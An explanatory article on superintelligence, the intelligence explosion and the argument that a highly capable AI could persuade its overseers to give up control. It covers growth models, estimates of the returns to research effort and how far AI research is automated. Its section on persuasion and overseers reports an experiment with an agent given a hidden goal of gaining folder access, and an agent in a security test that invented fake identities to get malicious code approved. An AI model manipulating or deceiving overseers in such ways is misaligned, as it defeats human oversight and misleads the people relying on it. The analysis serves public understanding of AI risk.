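# Superintelligence, the Singularity and Whether AI Could Manipulate Its Overseers

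## What superintelligence, the singularity and the control argument mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain, including social skill. None exists yet, and the term nearly always refers to a possible future AI system. The idea is part of one of the oldest arguments for worrying about AI, which combines two claims. The first is that machines that can improve machines would soon far surpass people. The second is that a machine that far ahead could persuade the people in charge of it to give up control. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often conflate them. An AI system might outperform every living scientist and still fail to persuade a stubborn overseer, or it might be very persuasive but have no talent for science.

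### Superintelligence

The argument goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that its successor could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

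Writers who repeat the passage often drop the condition. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, both end the quotation just before it. The omission matters because the condition contains the control problem. The machine supplies the instructions for controlling it, and somebody much less clever has to judge whether they are sound. Good was not especially gloomy about this. The paper's summary opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also thought that one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which turned out to be wrong.

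The present meaning of "superintelligence" comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, and named social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known with nearly the same definition.

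A superintelligence has to surpass people in many fields. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the best chess programs can now beat every human player. But Deep Blue was nowhere near a superintelligence, because it was superhuman only at chess and could not even discuss the game it had just won. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that computers have long outperformed people at narrow tasks from arithmetic to chess, which is why Bostrom's definition has to cover many domains. In 1998 Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do badly at many things that one person finds easy. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

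Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually produce the others. Speed alone may be of limited value, though. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thought would add up to a single human insight.

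The definition has since moved into politics. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, describes superintelligence as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the early signatories. By September 2026, two members of the US Congress were planning a bill to ban the technology, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

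None of these definitions sets a threshold precise enough for a law. Chalmers suggests a level as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. The MIT professor Max Tegmark told CBS News that a system smarter than all eight billion people together "would certainly count". A machine could meet the petition's definition and still fall well short of both of these levels.

Bostrom also mentions social skills. If these are part of the definition of superintelligence, then every superintelligence has them by definition, but we still don't know whether AI systems that advance rapidly in mathematics and programming will advance as rapidly in dealing with people. A system that advanced only in mathematics and programming would not strictly be a superintelligence, but it could still transform science and could still be dangerous.

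### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

An intelligence explosion, as the term is now used, is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Its speed depends partly on the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory, so the software loop has the shortest generation time, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first.

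"Singularity" is used less consistently. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, several of them barely related. Three matter most for this argument.

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he argued, we reach a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected that point between 2005 and 2030. Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race", but Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates the strong form of Vinge's claim with chess. To know where Deep Blue would move, a spectator would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The example supports something weaker than total unpredictability, because a spectator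 who cannot guess one of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence who will win.

Other writers, most famously Ray Kurzweil, use "singularity" to mean accelerating change. On this view, technological progress speeds up further progress and follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can put approximate dates on future inventions. Accelerating change in this sense does not require a break in the trend, because an exponential curve has no special point and never reaches infinity.

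In mathematics, by contrast, a singularity can be a finite time at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. Chalmers quotes a calculation of this kind that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that AI systems as fast as people take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

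2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The model fits an infinite number of doublings into four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules this out, and Sandberg observes that few people, if any, believe in infinite progress. But an impossible endpoint does not make the model useless. Sandberg treats such singularities as idealisations that can mark a real and abrupt change, after which the model no longer applies. If a physical limit stopped the series after ten doublings, machines would still become about a thousand times faster in just under four years.

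The weak point is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much work as the last, the faster researchers would still need two years for every doubling, and growth would be exponential at a steady rate, with no acceleration. Economists of AI use a number called the returns to research effort to describe whether a growing research workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It is 1 in the steady case, and progress accelerates when it is above 1.

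Chalmers calls Yudkowsky's series a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because a faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent. Yudkowsky later complained that people combine different ideas about the singularity even though their strong versions conflict. If smooth curves let forecasters predict far in advance when inventions will arrive, then the future is not unpredictable in Vinge's sense, and no explosion will break the curves. Kurzweil's charts are therefore awkward evidence for an intelligence explosion, although people often use them that way.

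The confusion over the word "singularity" extends to the heads of AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk made the same claim, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Axios explains the word as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is the start of an intelligence explosion. That is a much weaker claim than saying that prediction has failed or that anything is heading for infinity.

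### Persuasion, manipulation and overseers

Persuasion is influencing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misrepresenting facts or exploiting biases instead of giving sound reasons. This distinction follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts manipulation with "rational persuasion", which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The paper classes deception as the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. It puts coercion in a separate category because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. However, a threat typed into a chat window is still communication, and an overseer could give in to it.

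El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later Google DeepMind team (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scheme and separates two harms. Manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their reasoning, even if it fails to influence them, and it may also lead them to make a bad decision.

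*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers a rival definition, in which AI manipulation is covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The two definitions can give different results when an AI system seeks access to a server and gives an employee only true and relevant reasons for granting it, without disclosing its purpose. This is manipulation under the rival definition because the objective is hidden, but it is doubtful under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition because every reason was a good one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious among researchers. Where that boundary falls matters little for the control argument, which needs the broader term, persuasion, because the employee grants access either way.

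That employee is an overseer, a person whose approval, monitoring or power to stop an AI system is one of the safeguards on it. Overseers need not be senior or expert. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public discussed a new website with an AI coding agent. In one version, the agent had a hidden goal of getting permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder, and the safeguard was the participant's willingness to refuse.

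Superhuman persuasion is persuasion more effective than that of the best human persuaders. The term means little unless it is tied to a specific task and a margin of improvement. A system that shifts opinions on tax policy slightly further than the best professional campaigners can meets this definition, but it might have no chance of persuading a trained operator to break a rule that the operator understands and has promised to keep.

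### The control argument

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to do AI research.
2. Their capability then rises far above the human level, perhaps fast.
3. That superiority includes skill at influencing people.
4. At least one such system has aims that its overseers would reject.
5. The safeguards on it depend on human judgement.
6. The safeguards can therefore fail through persuasion.

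Vinge made most of this argument in 1993. He wrote that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists manipulation among the ways AI systems could evade oversight if people were losing control of them.

The conclusion is only that the safeguards can fail, not that they will. The argument also doesn't strictly depend on an intelligence explosion. If AI reached the same level of capability slowly, the later steps would still hold, though overseers would have years to learn from smaller failures along the way. Doubts about step 3 weaken this particular argument more, but they don't show that a powerful system would be safe, because it might get around its overseers without persuading anyone.

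Steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 are the subject of what follows. Step 4 is a separate question, and a large one: whether developers can reliably give AI systems the aims they intend. The conclusion depends on it. A superbly persuasive system that wanted what its overseers wanted would have no reason to talk them out of their safeguards, and Good's word "docile" simply assumes such a system. (A human wrongdoer could supply the bad aims instead, by turning a persuasive system on somebody else's overseers.)

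In late 2026 AI met none of the definitions of superintelligence, but it had passed the best people in some fields while trailing ordinary people in others. OpenAI's models had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and Axios reported that an Anthropic agent in a security test had invented fake identities to try to get a real developer to approve malicious code. Yet Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News in September that AI was "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said people were still better at multitasking. "Nowhere near" is hard to accept for mathematics, but Mitchell was talking about general capabilities, where the claim is more convincing. As for step 1, AI was already helping to build its successors, though Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the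 results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

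## The case for an intelligence explosion

AI systems already help build their successors, and the case for an intelligence explosion is that this help will compound. I. J. Good made the argument in a few sentences in 1965. David Chalmers restated it in 2010 as a series of premises, and economists have since expressed it as an equation whose parameters they can estimate from data. In 2026, AI companies began to report how much of their own research AI was doing, so the case no longer rests on theory alone.

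### From Good to Chalmers

Good's inference is missing a step. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must be better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't obviously follow that it could design a machine better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step by arguing that people designed the first such machine, so it can be no better than the best machine people can design. A better designer can improve on that best machine, and therefore on itself. Its successor is a better designer again, so the same argument applies to every later generation.

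Even with this repair, the inference doesn't show that an explosion would follow, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than the best human designer, and each later gain is half as large as the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never get more than 20% ahead of that designer.

In his full argument, Chalmers closes that gap with an extra assumption. He uses "AI" for a human-level system, "AI+" for one beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

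1. People will build AI before long.
2. If they do, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with the condition that no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle keeps people or machines from using their abilities.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could in principle emulate, and that blind evolution produced intelligence, so deliberate engineering should be able to as well. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can improve to make more intelligent ones. He gives having children as an example of a method that isn't extendible, since better sex doesn't lead to cleverer babies. Machine learning looks like an extendible method. In Forethought's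 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code and hold a coherent conversation, while GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. Chalmers had no such example in 2010, and the second premise is stronger now.

The third premise needs the extra assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the gains compound, and intelligence grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could break the thesis, and offered no measurements to rule this out.

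The argument also has little to do with speed. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. If progress from the human level to superintelligence took 40 years, it would satisfy every premise but be far too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. Later work tries to quantify both the proportionality thesis and the speed of progress.

### The feedback loop

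Recent versions of the argument mostly replace intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure well, with research work, which is easier to count. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the research and do it faster, which amounts to a larger research workforce. That workforce then builds still better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

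Hinton is one of the authors, along with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when investors expect a great deal from AI. But the paper's main recommendation is that governments watch those companies more closely, which makes it less likely to be marketing. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not an independent check on their earlier work for Forethought.

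The loop could be powerful because a company that has an AI that can do AI research can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers today.

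That calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems, but the first such system might cost far more. Forethought considers a case in which AI needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. This workforce would grow as running costs fell, but it might not jump enormously on the first day.

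Older technologies also have feedback loops. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, for example, but people still do much of the work, and their number doesn't grow when the chips improve. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could differ because it takes over a growing share of the tasks, so each advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next. They estimate that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

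Most recent work concentrates on software, meaning algorithms, training data, code and everything else apart from the hardware. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once. Forethought puts the main delay at about three months, the time needed to train a leading new model, and improvements to an existing model take much less. New hardware takes longer, because although factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, at recent rates they would need about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist, and a new factory takes years to build. AI companies also have direct access to their own software work and the data it generates, whereas much of the knowledge behind chip-making passes from master to apprentice at other firms.

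Feedback loops that include hardware are slower than the software loop but more likely to accelerate. Forethought gives about a 50% chance that software alone would sustain accelerating progress after full automation, about 75% if AI also automates chip design, and about 90% if robots also build the chips and the factories. These odds are the group's own judgement and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They imply that the most likely kind of intelligence explosion would take years to start, and that outsiders could see it coming from the construction sites.

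### The growth model

In his series of ever-shorter doublings, Yudkowsky assumed that each doubling requires the same amount of work. Eth and Davidson's toy model drops that assumption. It starts with one AI researcher, running on a fixed stock of computers and writing one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the system's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings require.

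| | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second doubling | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third doubling | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.125 |

Ideas get harder to find in both the fizzle and the explosion. In the fizzle, the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the explosion, the number needed grows by half each time while the workforce doubles, so progress speeds up and the series reaches infinity after eight months. If the number needed exactly doubles, progress stays steady.

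Economists use a more general equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as follows:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add to output. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is less than 1, the speed less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

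The growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, or δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises, because researchers find the easier ideas first. The rate stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which is roughly what Jones thought had happened in the economy as a whole.

Full automation changes L. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that A measures how efficiently it runs. Then the amount of labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by A:

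L = C·A

Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A then gives the new growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δ C^λ is constant, and the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as the software improves. The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. This is in effect Chalmers's proportionality thesis with research output in place of intelligence.

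Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort, *r*, as the ratio λ/β, which researchers can estimate from history. For software quality (A) to improve at a constant rate while the human workforce (L) grows, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. This makes *r* the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort, which is how Eth and Davidson define it.

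Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. Both versions of *r* equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold for acceleration is the same, but elsewhere they usually differ.

Two made-up examples show how much the growth rate depends on which side of the threshold the returns fall. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. If software becomes a thousand times better, the growth rate is multiplied by 1,000^0.2, so it roughly quadruples. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the returns are 0.5 and Ord's exponent is 0.7. The same improvement multiplies the growth rate by 1,000^(−0.3), which cuts it to about an eighth.

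Software progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought works through a case in which the returns are only 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. That is perhaps similar to what the leading AI systems gain in a year today from better software and more hardware together. If the returns are 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

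The model leaves out increases in the intelligence of AI researchers, which Good would have thought essential. Because A stands for efficiency, an "explosion" in the model produces a vast number of equally capable AI researchers. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was the better use of its time. Chan and colleagues try to account for greater capability by counting a more capable system as proportionally more researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". The mathematics therefore best supports a huge increase in research labour, and getting from there to superintelligence depends on the expectation that so much labour would find a way to build it.

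### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people improving it has grown. In Eth and Davidson's roughest example, the efficiency of a typical kind of computer algorithm working on large datasets has improved by about 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives returns of about 4, which Eth and Davidson advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

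The research group Epoch AI did this more carefully for several fields, and Eth and Davidson collected the results. The central estimate was 1.4 for computer vision, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. After allowing for improvements that these studies missed, Eth and Davidson guessed that the returns for AI software were between 1 and 4. Because past researchers had growing amounts of computing power and the model assumes a fixed amount, they then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes the threshold.

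Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research and measured each one's workforce by counting everyone who had published a paper in it. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% credible intervals, which should each contain the true value with 90% probability, are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below the threshold, which would mean a fizzle.

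The true figure could also be outside these ranges, because the estimates have weaknesses that more data of the same kind wouldn't fix. Counting authors is a crude measure of research effort. If the count leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed ideas, the estimate could be too high or too low. Growing computing power may have produced some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers, which would make them too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low. Economists have tested equations of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would involve double-digit rates or far more.

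From these estimates Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would speed up. Averaging the central estimates across the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires about eight and a half doublings. The paper rounds this up to nine and starts from the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months:

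4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So about a year and a half after full automation, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today, making a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. That would meet the definition of an intelligence explosion. The calculation assumes that the returns stay at these levels and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows progress.

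The 17-month estimate is sensitive to its inputs. The paper uses an average λ of 1.40, but λ can't exceed 1 in Jones's model because doubling the workforce isn't supposed to more than double the work done. Capping λ at 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β lengthens the estimate to about 23 months. The paper also starts from today's rate of progress, although a sudden increase in the workforce would probably raise it immediately. If the first doubling took one month, which Eth and Davidson consider plausible, the estimate would fall to less than four months.

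If the series continues past the ninth doubling, it reaches infinity after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold mark, so the model must fail by then. Chan and colleagues accept that real constraints would prevent this, since some problems can only be solved one after another. The tenfold forecast also requires the returns to hold up while software becomes several hundred times better.

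An intelligence explosion doesn't require growth to reach infinity. Ord describes equations, such as one in which dA/dt is proportional to A log A, where growth eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

All these estimates treat software research as a closed system. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects it to the rest of the economy. In the paper's model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help software developers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, which could happen even if the software loop were too weak by itself. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other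 sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years.

### How much AI research is automated

The growth model describes what happens once AI does all the research. How close we are to that point depends on what happens inside a few companies, and Anthropic has published the most about it.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

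The share of code that AI writes is a weak guide to the share of research it does, because much of a researcher's effort goes into deciding what to build. Chan and colleagues take a more relevant figure from a later Anthropic publication, which reports the proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If this figure measures what it appears to measure, it is the most important number in this part of the argument, because L in the model stands for labour, not lines of code. But Anthropic was reporting on its own work, and five months is a short period from which to project a trend.

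AI models do well on tests of some research skills. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. In another experiment, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method didn't transfer well to full-sized models.

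AI does worse when nobody has set the goal. Anthropic says its staff are still better at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognising dead ends. To see whether that lead is shrinking, the company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, so the improvement between the two dates is more informative than either score.

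The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. As reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but that estimate is very uncertain.

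METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up even though its researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. This finding is much more relevant to the argument than any count of lines of code, because it measures the speed of progress itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using the newest internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered such polls very weak evidence. If those estimates were anywhere near right, a twelvefold gain for individuals had produced only a twofold gain for the company.

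METR's result also calls for caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in Epoch's own capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, around when companies began building models that reason step by step before answering. A new technique can therefore produce a one-off acceleration as large as the one METR measured. An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating, which a single doubling can't establish.

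Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Chan and colleagues say the gains from automation had not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

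### When full automation might arrive

In May 2026, Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Clark didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, as a proof of concept.

Clark bases the forecast on the combined trend of many tests and admits that each has flaws. On SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Scores on other tests were lower. When AI systems had to turn raw language models into useful assistants, the best scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human experts.

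Clark also doubted that AI could invent radically new ideas, but argued that it might not need to. Most progress in AI comes from making a system larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. An AI system that could only do the routine work would still advance the field, though more slowly. Since then, OpenAI's models have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which weakens the doubt about originality, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.

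Other dates fall in the same period. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI would handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Clark uses the same task-length measurements as Chan and colleagues, and OpenAI's date is a goal, not a prediction.

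Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either. If Clark's 60% and Forethought's 50% chance that software progress would then accelerate are both right, the chance of both happening is about 30%. This is only a rough guide, because it combines two personal judgements about different things and leaves out the possibility that governments or companies would slow the research down.

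## The case that AI progress will stay gradual or level off

Most sceptics accept that AI helps to build better AI but doubt the help will compound for long. The remaining problems could get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, or a shortage of one input, such as computing power, could limit progress even if the other inputs were plentiful. Some add that even very fast progress inside AI companies would take years to change much outside them.

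### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human average. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level, and disputes only the growth after that. The claim he rejects is stronger than the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, which would only have to compress years of progress into months. He could therefore be right about the long run even if AI progress sped up tenfold for a year or two.

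In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks growth this unusual needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth seldom lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion. But Ord points out that a model can fail eventually and still be right about a long stretch before that. Population growth was accelerating in 1960.

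Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because companies spent vastly more on research. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) draws on the same economic research, which suggests that overall research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Thorstad says AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as people, because the problems themselves get harder.

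That is probably true, but the growth equation behind the case for an explosion already allows for it. Most central estimates of the returns are still above the threshold, though with wide uncertainty.

Thorstad is more persuasive about how little such estimates can prove. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only somewhat better than an average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad replies that the example comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without designing anything comparable. Ord's mathematics supports the first objection. Returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out runaway growth,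 because they could change later.

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

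The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of winning, and Ord sees no agreed reason to prefer one measure to the other. Chalmers's argument has the same problem, because saying that each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer means nothing until somebody chooses a scale. Models that count research labour avoid the problem, but they don't measure intelligence itself.

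### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe AI as a "normal technology". They expect its effects to spread as fast as people and organisations change how they work, and that change is usually slow. A tool can improve quickly in the laboratory while hospitals and law firms take years to reorganise around it.

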